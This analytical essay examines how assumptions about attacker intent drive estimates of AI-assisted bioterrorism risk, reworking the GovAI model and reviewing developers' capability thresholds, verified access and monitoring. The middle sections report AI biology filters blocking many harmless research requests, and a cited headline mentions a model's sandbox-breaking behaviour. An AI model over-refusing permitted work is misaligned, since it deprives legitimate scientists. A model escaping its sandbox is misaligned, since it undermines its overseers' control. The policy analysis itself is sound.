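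In an invented example, an attacker can use weapon A, which works 20% of the time, or weapon B, which works 18% of the time. Either kills 1,000 people if it works. Experts think there is a 70% chance that the attacker will choose A. The government then introduces a defence that cuts A's chance of success to 5%.

| Assumption about the attacker | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after | Reduction |
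|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps choosing A 70% of the time | 194 | 89 | 54% |
| Always chooses the better weapon | 200 | 180 | 10% |

With fixed probabilities, the defence seems to prevent more than half the deaths. Against an attacker who switches to B, it prevents a tenth.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) add that attackers may know things the experts don't. Someone considering a biological weapon can find out whether a chatbot will help with a difficult step before spending any money on it. An analyst who gives that step a 50% chance of success is averaging over those who got help and will go ahead, and those who didn't and will probably choose something else. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would therefore misjudge who attacks.

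The alternative comes from game theory. Instead of assigning a probability to each weapon, the analyst assumes that the attacker sees the defences and chooses whichever weapon does the most expected harm. The defender then chooses the defences $d$ that make the attacker's best option as weak as possible:

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{i}\ p_i(d) \times H_i$$

Here $p_i(d)$ is the chance that weapon $i$ works against those defences and $H_i$ is the harm it does. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of which weapon the attacker prefers, but it does require knowing what the attacker wants. Maximum harm fairly describes the aim of someone who hopes to end humanity, but it poorly describes the aim of the Rajneeshees, who wanted voters to stay at home.

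Defenders of probability models reply that a probability can describe the analyst's uncertainty about a decision without treating the attacker as a machine. The analyst can also make it depend on the defences and on how easy the weapon is. Righetti uses a simple version of this approach, raising the attempt rate when AI makes the work easier. Righetti also accepts advice from the same debate to keep such models simple, discuss the evidence in words alongside the numbers and show a range of expert opinion.

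The objection is strongest when a government is comparing two defences and when the attacker is an organisation like al-Qaeda, which studied its enemies and debated its options. It is weaker for lone actors, many of whom plan badly, tell other people what they intend or fixate on one method. Switching also matters less than in the example when the defence is against a weapon that could cause an epidemic. If weapon B were a bomb that kills 20 people, a defence that drove an attacker from a virus to the bomb would still greatly reduce the harm.

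Game theory also doesn't estimate how many people will decide to attack, which is the most difficult number to estimate. It can predict which weapon a determined attacker would choose, but it assumes that the attacker has already decided to attack. An analyst who wants to know how many attacks to expect still has to estimate the number of attackers separately.

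## How much do assumptions about intent change the estimated risk?

If AI makes five times as many people capable of an attack, and they are all as likely to try as the people who were capable before, the risk is five times as high. That holds whether one capable person in a million tries each year or one in a billion. The attempt rate multiplies the risk both before and after the change, so it cancels out of the ratio:

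$$\frac{C_{\text{AI}} \times r \times E}{C_0 \times r \times E} = \frac{C_{\text{AI}}}{C_0}$$

Here $C_0$ and $C_{\text{AI}}$ are the capable pool without and with AI, $r$ is the attempt rate, and $E$ is the chance that an attack causes an epidemic.

The number of extra attacks still depends on the attempt rate, and laboratory trials could produce the same results whether that rate is high or low. Suppose the number of capable people grows from 100,000 to 500,000. That would add 40 attempts a century at a rate of one attempt per million capable people a year, but only 0.4 at one per 100 million.

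Forecasters agree more about the ratio than about the absolute risk. Righetti's simulations put the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor at 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it, a sevenfold increase. The median estimates of his six expert reviewers were 0.2% and 0.6%, a threefold increase. He compares his result with the closest question in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, where the estimates rise from 0.3% to about 2%, also roughly sevenfold. But his 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, a factor of 85.

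The attempt rate cancels exactly only if it is the same for everyone or if AI enlarges every group in the same proportion, and neither is true in the GovAI model.

### Reworking the GovAI estimate

The table below multiplies the rounded inputs in Righetti's summary table. He did not publish the resulting figures. In the "AI" case, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to build an influenza virus and helps people write satisfactory attack plans.

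| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, no AI | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,100 |
| Capable people, AI | 40,200 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1,426,200 |
| Attempts per million a year, no AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Attempts per million a year, AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, no AI | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| The same, AI, attempt rates unchanged | 0.24% | 0.44% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
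| The same, AI, attempt rates as in the model | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% | 1.38% |

For example, if 11% of 20 million science graduates could build the virus, and 33% of those could manage the practical side, 726,000 people would be capable of an attack. With 0.06 attempts a year per million capable people and a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, they would add 0.87 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic.

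Righetti assumes that the attempt rates of science graduates and others double, which accounts for almost half of the added risk. If attempt rates stayed the same, the risk would grow less than fivefold, although the number of people capable of an attack would become about nine times as large. No trial of AI's capabilities could confirm the assumption that attempt rates double.

The totals of 0.17% and 1.4% are higher than the published 0.15% and 1.05%, mainly because the summary table uses different inputs from the detailed estimates behind it. The summary table assumes that 33% of graduates and others can manage the practical side, compared with 26% in the detailed estimate, and that 0.1% of others can build a virus without AI, compared with 0.05%. The detailed inputs give 0.15% and 1.1%. The small remaining gap exists because the published results come from 100,000 simulations that draw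 each input from a range. Most of those ranges are lopsided, so the median result can differ from the product of the best guesses.

Righetti's text also describes raising the practical success rate of novices to 50%, because anyone who can build a virus is probably unusually able. That would give risks of 0.2% and 2.0%. The summary table mislabels these success rates as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". Someone who took the label literally would calculate a risk of 2.4% with AI.

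On GovAI's web page, Righetti instead puts the yearly risk at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year or $120 billion in damage. The PDF gives 12,000 additional deaths and about $100 billion. The web page's risk figures match the median estimates of the PDF's reviewers, so they may come from a different draft. Readers who quote the risk should say which version they used, although both imply that AI makes it six or seven times as high.

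### How far the attempt rate moves the result

If everyone's attempt rate in the AI case were about an eighth of what Righetti assumes, the risk would fall from 1.4% to the 0.17% he starts with. An error that large is within his uncertainty, because his ranges for PhDs and graduates run from a tenth of his best guess to ten times it.

If the attempt rates are eight times too high, they are probably too high by the same factor without AI. The true baseline would then be about 0.02% a year, and AI would still multiply the risk by eight. The comparison is useful mainly to someone who considers a 0.17% yearly risk tolerable and wants to know how wrong the model would have to be for the risk with AI to be tolerable too.

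The next table varies one group's attempt rate at a time across Righetti's 90% range and keeps the other groups' rates at his best guess. In the AI case, the rates for graduates and others double, and so do their ranges.

| Attempt rate that changes | Yearly chance, no AI | Yearly chance, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.06–1.3% | 1.2–3.5% |
| Science graduates | 0.14–0.5% | 0.6–9% |
| Others | 0.16–0.6% | 1.2–9% |
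| All three together | 0.02–2% | 0.2–19% |

(The top figure is strictly 0.19 epidemics a year, which means a 17% chance of at least one.)

Without AI, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk, so their intentions matter most. With AI, their share falls to 18%, and science graduates account for 63%. A better understanding of specialists like Bruce Ivins would therefore improve an estimate of today's risk, but it would not help much to predict what 20 million graduates might do with an AI system good enough to teach them.

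The last row assumes that all three rates are wrong in the same direction. This is extreme but plausible, because the rates are based on much of the same evidence. For example, if most attempts leave no trace, all three rates are probably too low.

Capability and intent also reinforce each other's effect on the estimated risk. Righetti changed the assumptions for science graduates only. If 10% of them could build a virus instead of 1%, expected deaths from all groups would stay below 10,000 a year. If only their attempt rate rose, to one per million, deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, deaths would exceed 100,000, far more than the two separate figures combined.

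The doubling in the AI case is a mild version of this. The yearly risk with AI would be 0.8% if ease had no effect on attempts, and 5.9% if the attempt rates of graduates and others rose tenfold.

Uncertainty about intent also raises the expected harm, even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose the attempt rate among biology PhDs is equally likely to be 0.03, 0.3 or 3 per million. The middle value is 0.3, but the average is 1.1 because 3 is much further above 0.3 than 0.03 is below it. A log-normal curve fitted to Righetti's range gives an average of 0.8. Expected deaths depend on the average, so someone who thinks the attempt rate is probably tiny, but isn't sure, should expect more deaths than their best guess implies.

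The same effect appears in the published death tolls. Righetti describes his baseline of 2,000 deaths a year as the median of the simulations. Multiplying 0.17% by his average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,300, and the same calculation for the AI case gives 34,000 instead of his 14,000. These higher averages depend heavily on the top of each range, where the evidence is weakest. Good reason to rule out three attempts per million PhDs can bring the average most of the way back to the middle value.

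Assumptions about intent can determine whether a risk seems large enough to act on. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, so 12,000 additional deaths a year amount to about $100 billion. He concludes that the AI case meets the definition of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. That definition refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If attempts were a tenth as frequent, the extra harm would be about 1,200 deaths and $10 billion a year, which is hard to call severe on the same reading. But if the definition refers to the harm from a single event, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people meets it however rare attempts are.

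Righetti's laboratory success rates already allow for people who give up. An analyst could easily make the mistake of combining them with a rate that counts only attempts lasting three months. This would subtract the quitters twice and make the calculated risk about a third of what it should be.

### If motive and skill are related

Righetti gives skilled people higher attempt rates, while Amodei suspects that they seldom have the motive. The table below compares the two views by holding the worldwide number of attempts at 2.6 a year, as Righetti's baseline rates imply, and changing only who makes them. That total includes attempts by people who have no chance of success. The comparison also assumes that attempt rates stay the same when AI arrives.

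| Who attempts | Yearly chance, no AI | Yearly chance, AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs 10 times as often as graduates, 30 times as often as others | 0.17% | 0.81% | 4.7-fold |
| Everyone equally often | 0.04% | 0.34% | 9.4-fold |
| PhDs a tenth as often as everyone else | 0.03% | 0.33% | 10-fold |

If skilled people are unusually peaceful, the risk is lower both with and without AI, but AI increases it by a larger factor. Assuming that PhDs are peaceful, rather than as likely as everyone else to intend an attack, changes the estimate little, because there are so few PhDs that most of the risk already comes from the other groups.

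The conclusion reverses if we hold today's risk fixed instead of the number of attempts. Suppose we were confident that the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI is 0.17%. If PhDs attempt attacks more often than others, AI raises that chance to 0.8%. If they attempt attacks a tenth as often, there must be many more willing people among the unskilled to produce today's 0.17%, so AI raises the chance to about 1.8%. Amodei's view is therefore more alarming if we start from an estimate of today's risk than if we start from an estimate of how many people want to carry out an attack.

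Skill and motive may also be related within a group. The model assumes that a graduate who wants to start an epidemic is as likely as any other graduate to be able to build a virus. Would-be attackers could be more determined than their classmates, or more disturbed and disorganised. Suppose 5% of them could succeed without AI and 15% with it, compared with 1% and 11% of graduates in general. If attempt rates stayed the same, AI would raise the total risk from 0.33% to 0.97%, a threefold increase instead of nearly fivefold. A trial of ordinary graduates would then overstate how much AI multiplies the risk, but the absolute risk would be higher than the model's estimate with or without AI.

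### Thirty years without an epidemic attack

No lone actor is known to have caused an epidemic, and it is tempting to conclude that the risk must be very small. The record is too short to show that. If the yearly chance $p$ is constant and each year is independent, the chance of a quiet record over 30 years is

$$(1-p)^{30}$$

The chance of seeing no attack in 30 years falls to 5% when the yearly risk $p$ is about 9.5%. The usual shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 10%. Thirty years without an attack are therefore good evidence against a yearly risk above about 10%, but they can't exclude a risk of 1%, because the chance of seeing no attack would then be 74%.

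| Yearly chance of an attack that causes an epidemic | Chance of none in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0.17% | 95% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 1.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 4% |

The period without an attack is only 1.6 times as likely under a risk of 0.17% as under one of 1.7%, so someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should still take the higher one seriously. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an attack.

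The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Righetti notes that synthetic biology emerged as a field only in about the last 20 years, and violence tends to come in waves. If the rate varies, the record caps only the sum of the yearly risks over the period, at about three. If the risk had climbed steadily from near zero, the latest year's risk could be as high as 19% without making the record surprising. A sudden improvement in AI is the extreme case, because none of the 30 years includes one.

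An epidemic's origin can be hard to establish, too. Righetti gives the 1977 influenza pandemic as an example of an outbreak that scientists believe was not natural and attribute to a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. If they are right, investigators can fail to settle exactly how a pandemic began even when people caused it.

Attempts should be more informative than successful attacks, because they are probably much more common. At Righetti's rate, 20 million science graduates would make about 18 attempts in 30 years. If investigators detected every attempt and had found none by graduates acting alone, the upper limit on the rate would be 0.005 attempts per million graduates a year, a sixth of his best guess. That would be strong evidence that his rate is too high.

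Investigators don't detect every attempt. Some experts believe that the public hears of fewer than one ricin case in thirty. If the same were true of virus projects, the upper limit would rise thirtyfold to 0.15 per million, well above Righetti's estimate. The record is therefore consistent both with very few people being willing and with dozens having started and given up unnoticed. Better evidence on how often such plots stay hidden would narrow the estimate of the attempt rate more than another decade without an epidemic would.

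### Which assumptions move the answer most

Each row of the last table changes one assumption in the AI case, which otherwise gives a yearly risk of 1.4%. The ranges are Righetti's, except the one for how much the number of attempts grows as attacks become easier, which runs from no increase to a tenfold increase.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of an epidemic, AI |
|---|---|
| Attempt rates of all groups | 0.2–19% |
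| How attempts respond to ease | 0.8–5.9% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 0.5–2.8% |
| Number of people in each group | 0.6–2.9% |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 0.7–2.8% |

The assumed attempt rate affects the estimated risk far more than any other assumption compared here. The second most influential assumption, how the number of attempts changes when attacks become easier, is also about intent. The comparison leaves out the chance of laboratory success because the AI case sets it by assuming a particular trial result.

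Expected deaths depend about as much on the size of an epidemic as on the attempt rate. Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic, from 100,000 to 10 million, also spans a factor of 100. Most of the estimates he compares put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, or between 400,000 and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are left out. In a further scenario, the same number of people try, but AI also helps to discover more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

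Better trials would reduce the uncertainty about capability but leave most of the uncertainty about the other inputs. If the inputs vary independently and follow log-normal distributions, Righetti's ranges give a 90% range for the risk from science graduates without AI in which the top is about 670 times the bottom. Measuring exactly how many of these graduates could build a virus would reduce that ratio to about 215, while knowing exactly how many would try would reduce it to about 100.

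## Should AI developers and governments plan for capability alone?

Developers can test what an AI system can do before they release it, but they have no comparable way to measure how many people want to start an epidemic. Most therefore base their safeguards on capability. They publish capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and test new models against them.

### Whom the thresholds describe

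OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each contain two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Zhang (2026) surveys twelve developers' policies in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and quotes Google DeepMind's wording.

| Threshold | Whom the AI system would help | What defines them |
|---|---|---|
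| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Skill |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert developing a new kind of threat, or nobody, if the system could do all the laboratory work itself | Skill |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Skill |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Skill and money |
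| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Resources |

CB-1 concerns known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.

None of these thresholds defines people by motive. Of the twelve developers in Zhang's survey, which runs to April 2026, four (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) don't describe CBRN attackers. The other eight mostly describe them by education, skill or money. Four of those eight also use a word that hints at motive: "malicious" (Magic), "determined" (G42), "incentivized" (Meta) and "terrorists" (OpenAI). Zhang quotes no estimate from any developer of how many such people exist or how likely they are to attempt an attack.

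The thresholds still depend on an assumption about intent. OpenAI justifies its High threshold by saying that a model that reaches it would significantly increase the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors. Anthropic gave a similar reason in an earlier version of its policy, saying that the capability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage. Both companies measure growth in the number of people capable of an attack and assume that enough of them would attempt one for that growth to matter.

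Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A plausible route to the harm is enough to meet the first criterion, and none of the criteria concerns how often anyone would take that route. OpenAI adds in a footnote that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

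### How developers have applied them

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. Fortune (2025) had reported a month earlier that the company expected some of its next models to reach that level. A precautionary rating requires neither proof that a model has crossed the threshold nor evidence that anyone intends to misuse it, so OpenAI acted on a possible capability. The laboratory trial held that summer found no clear gain for novices, but it was too small to show that the precaution was unnecessary.

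In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, as it had for Opus 5 in July. It decided that the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not reached CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed that threshold. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

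Decisions like this rest on judgement as well as measurement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. In June 2026 Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. It thought the model without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Capability is easier to test than intent, but test results near a threshold still leave much room for disagreement.

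Governments have mostly left these decisions to the companies. Zhang reports that government rules covering CBRN misuse, such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, have so far required transparency more than specific technical safeguards.

### The case for setting intent aside

Intent is hard to detect. If the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins mailed anthrax while working in a US Army laboratory among colleagues who knew him. An AI developer usually knows much less about its users than an employer knows about its staff. It can, however, test a model's capabilities before release, although the tests are imperfect.

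Intent can also change quickly. Aum Shinrikyo ran candidates for parliament in 1990 and began seeking botulinum toxin after they lost. A company that waited for signs of such a change would have to build its safeguards after the danger had appeared. Anthropic's public policy history (2026) shows that in October 2024 its teams were still developing safeguards for a level of capability that none of its models had reached. Starting early makes sense if attackers can change their aims faster than engineers can build and test safeguards.

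The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. As Zhang points out, none of this is possible once people have their own copies. The developer would have to predict what people will want for as long as the model remains useful. Zhang also cites an estimate that open-weight models are only six months to a year behind the best closed ones, so holding back a few closed models gives limited protection.

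Finally, a single success could kill millions of people, so even a very low attempt rate may justify a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $K$ a year and prevents a share $f$ of the epidemics that newly capable people would otherwise cause. Its benefits exceed its cost if the attempt rate among those people is above

$$r^{*} = \frac{K}{f \times \Delta C \times E \times D \times V}$$

$\Delta C$ is the number of newly capable people, $E$ is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, $D$ is the average number of deaths in an epidemic and $V$ is the value of preventing one death. For the case where AI helps science graduates, Righetti's rounded inputs give about 1.27 million newly capable people, a 20% chance of an epidemic and $8.75 million per death. The table assumes 1 million deaths per epidemic, which fits Righetti's published estimate of about 12,000 additional deaths a year. With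 Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, the break-even rates would be 60% lower. The table's costs are invented, as is the assumption that the safeguard prevents half of the epidemics.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Break-even attempts per million capable people a year | Compared with Righetti's average of about 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0009 | About 50 times lower |
| $10 billion | 0.009 | About 5 times lower |
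| $100 billion | 0.09 | About twice as high |

The $1 billion safeguard would be worth its cost as long as Righetti's attempt rates are less than 50 times too high, so justifying it doesn't require a precise rate. The $100 billion safeguard would be worth its cost only if attempts were at least twice as common as Righetti estimates, or epidemics at least twice as deadly as the table assumes.

The calculation also depends on the size of the disaster. If an average epidemic killed 10,000 people instead of 1 million, the $1 billion safeguard would break even at 0.09 attempts per million, twice Righetti's average. Setting intent aside is therefore much easier to defend for contagious pathogens than for chlorine or ricin, which have killed few people in terrorist attacks.

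### The costs of ignoring intent

Taken literally, a capability-only test would restrict nearly all useful knowledge. A microbiology textbook would fail the test because it could help an attacker grow bacteria, even though few of its readers want to hurt anyone.

Developers avoid this result by considering only severe harms and by comparing a model with older tools. For its High threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These limits answer much of the objection, but because the dates are fixed and ordinary tools improve, a model could cross the threshold while adding almost nothing to what people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI allows for this in one situation, when another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards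 if it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

Legitimate scientists bear much of the burden of planning for capability alone. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5, its most capable general-access model, by about 85% because too many of the blocks were false alarms. If the change let nothing dangerous through, at least that share of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

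Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, although early testing found about 40% fewer biology blocks than in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the blocks in Fable 5.1 were unnecessary.

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that the harm to scientists is modest and, unlike an epidemic, reversible. When Fable blocks a scientist's request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead, and Anthropic relaxed its filters when it saw how many harmless requests they caught. That's a good reply for a chemist who loses an afternoon, but a weaker one for virology as a whole. If worse answers delay a vaccine, people may die who would otherwise have lived, and nobody will be able to identify them.

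### Attention to ordinary attacks

Effort spent on biological weapons may also leave less for preventing more likely attacks. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, that AI companies have concentrated on CBRN weapons while terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the Paris attacks, which killed 130. He thinks better knowledge, planning and logistics explain most of the difference in deaths within each pair, and that AI can help with all three.

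Brobst is right that terrorists have already used AI to plan conventional attacks and are not known to have succeeded with a contagious pathogen. But his paired examples overstate what AI could add. By his own account, the Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training as well as manuals, and the Paris attackers had the support of an organisation, whereas a chatbot can't supply extra gunmen.

He recommends that companies hire experts on conventional weapons, help the police and intelligence agencies identify suspicious accounts, and restrict help with weapons manuals and parts. Those restrictions would have the same problem as restrictions on biology, because soldiers, historians and engineers also read weapons manuals. His request that companies weigh a threat's probability as well as its magnitude is harder to answer, because capability tests can't measure that probability.

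How often people attempt an attack can change which threat deserves more attention. As an invented example, suppose conventional terrorism kills 10,000 people a year and AI makes it 20% deadlier, which adds 2,000 deaths. Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics is about 12,000 additional deaths a year, so epidemics would deserve more attention. If people attempted them a tenth as often as he assumes, the figure would be 1,200, and conventional attacks would deserve more. A company can decide to guard against both without knowing the attempt rate, but it needs to know the rate to divide a limited budget sensibly between them.

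### Peter Bergen's warning from Iraq

Peter Bergen cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of what can happen when a government overestimates a threat. American officials believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda, but he had none. Bergen puts the death toll of the invasion and the civil war that followed at some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war also produced a version of the danger it was meant to prevent, because it helped create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later used chlorine in its bombs.

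The Bush administration based its case for invading Iraq on Saddam's intent as well as Iraq's capability. It was wrong about the capability and its view of his intent was an unfounded guess, so better evidence on either could have weakened the case for war. The invasion is also a loose comparison for AI safeguards, because nobody could undo it, while a company can loosen a filter within weeks. Iraq is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for actions with more serious downsides, but it doesn't justify rejecting precautions whose downsides are minor.

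Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may now give terrorists abilities they have always lacked, and he doesn't dismiss warnings about AI as hype. The same officials had earlier discounted al-Qaeda because they were preoccupied with hostile states, and 9/11 took them by surprise.

Governments have less reason than companies to ignore intent. They have police and intelligence agencies that can investigate it, and must divide money between preparing for bombs, chemical attacks and epidemics. A company deciding whether its model should answer a question about a virus usually knows little about the person asking, so it can reasonably start from capability. Three proposals would let it partly consider who is asking and why.

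### Profiles of possible attackers

Zhang proposes that developers write a profile of the attacker they have in mind before they test a model, particularly if they plan to release it with open weights. The profile scores the attacker on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and the time they are willing to spend.

One example is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory but little money, and has pursued an attack for several months. Zhang suggests that this person would gain little from an AI system that explains biology but might gain more from one that helps with planning. A test should therefore use planning tasks and participants with doctoral training. A trial with undergraduates would be a poor guide to how much AI would help this person.

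Profiles like this would make tests easier to compare. If one company tests novices and another tests experts, their results can differ even if their models are equally dangerous. The method also puts assumptions in writing, so outsiders can check them. In Zhang's example, the text describes the researcher as having little experience beyond ordinary chatbots, but the score is for people who run their own models.

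The six attributes do not include motive. Zhang calls the imaginary researcher "ideologically committed", but a peaceful graduate student working long hours on a vaccine could have the same scores. A developer can therefore fill in a profile without any evidence of intent.

Developers cannot, however, test every profile. Five of the attributes have five levels and one has four, which makes 12,500 possible combinations. Choosing well among them requires some idea of which kinds of people are likely to attempt an attack. Without it, a developer may spend its effort on a vivid but nonexistent type of attacker, or miss a common type that nobody imagined. Adding an estimated attempt rate to each profile, with a wide range, would at least make the developer's guess explicit.

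Time is the attribute closest to intent, since people who work on a plot for months have shown some commitment. Zhang's time levels for physical attacks are based on the American Terrorism Study, in which a quarter of the plots with known dates took 286 days or more to prepare. But only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates, and abandoned plots are probably missing, which would make plotters look more persistent than they are. Most of the plots also presumably involved guns or bombs rather than months of laboratory work.

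For an open-weight model, the most dangerous mistake is to define the likely attacker too narrowly. If a developer releases a model because it gives novices little help, experts can still download it. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about.

### Verified access for researchers

Companies can also offer a restricted model to the public and a less restricted one to users they have vetted. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Organisations pursuing "beneficial applications" in biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 2024 Anthropic planned to judge applicants for such access by their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their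 work.

OpenAI has a similar programme for defence against disease. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists public-health agencies, national laboratories, universities, companies and non-profit groups among the possible users. The company considers an institution's mission, expertise, governance and safeguards before granting access. It then monitors how the institution uses the model and can limit or withdraw access.

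These checks look for evidence of good intent rather than bad. An institution can show its publications, funding and safety record, but none of this proves what each employee intends. The checks work mainly by limiting how many people have access.

Righetti's figures suggest that this could be very effective. The table is based on the assumptions that every biology PhD in the world gets the unrestricted model, that safeguards stop everyone else completely, and that no open-weight model offers the same help.

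| Who gets AI help | Yearly chance of an epidemic | The same, if PhDs attempt ten times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| Biology PhDs only | 0.29% | 2.5% |
| Everyone | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With Righetti's attempt rates, verified access would avoid about 90% of the risk that AI adds, even if the checks identified no dangerous PhDs. If PhDs attempted attacks ten times as often, the top of his range, it would avoid a little under half. Verified access can therefore be useful without evidence about each applicant's intent, but its value depends on how peaceful specialists are as a group. In practice, a company would admit far fewer people than assumed in the table, and its safeguards against everyone else would be imperfect.

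The Ivins case shows how verified access could fail. He worked on a vaccine at a respected government laboratory, so he would probably have passed any check based on mission and expertise. Checking an institution is weak protection against its own staff. Monitoring after approval might help, although an expert's preparations for an attack could look much like his normal work.

Verified access can also exclude people who mean no harm. An independent researcher, a small company or a university in a poor country may do valuable work but lack the compliance staff and formal governance that a large American laboratory has. Publishing the number of rejected applications, with the reasons, would help outsiders judge how often this happens.

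### Monitoring how people use AI

Monitoring lets developers judge people by what they do with a model. OpenAI's framework combines automated and human checks to catch misuse before it leads to unacceptable harm. Anthropic's 2024 plan included filters to check conversations as they happened and slower systems to examine them in more detail afterwards.

The evidence this produces is usually about behaviour rather than motive. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The summary in ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the activity to "bad actors", which implies that the company knew what these people wanted. "Could support" describes what the research might make possible,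 and it fits whether the scientists were working on a weapon, studying a disease or doing defensive research for a government.

Anthropic also said it had added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could help to make weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). That response makes sense whichever explanation is true, because Anthropic can restrict dangerous research without determining anyone's motives. But the restriction also affects every other scientist who does similar work.

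The evidence a company needs before acting against a user should depend on how much the action could harm an innocent person. Refusing one request does little harm to an innocent user, so a company can refuse based on the request's content alone. Closing an account can interrupt someone's work, and reporting a person to the police can ruin an innocent person's life. Before doing either, a company should have signs of a real plan, such as threats, attempts to buy materials under false pretences or repeated deception about the purpose of the work. Brobst would go further and have companies help the authorities find accounts used for illicit activities, even if the conversations break no rules. That might stop an attack, but because serious attackers are rare, most people identified on weak evidence would be harmless.

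Waiting for strong evidence is also risky, because someone may get the help they need before their behaviour looks suspicious, or may split their questions between several companies so that none of them sees the whole plan. Companies could reduce that second problem by sharing information about the most serious cases, though users would lose some privacy. Neither monitoring nor information sharing helps with a person who runs an open-weight model at home.
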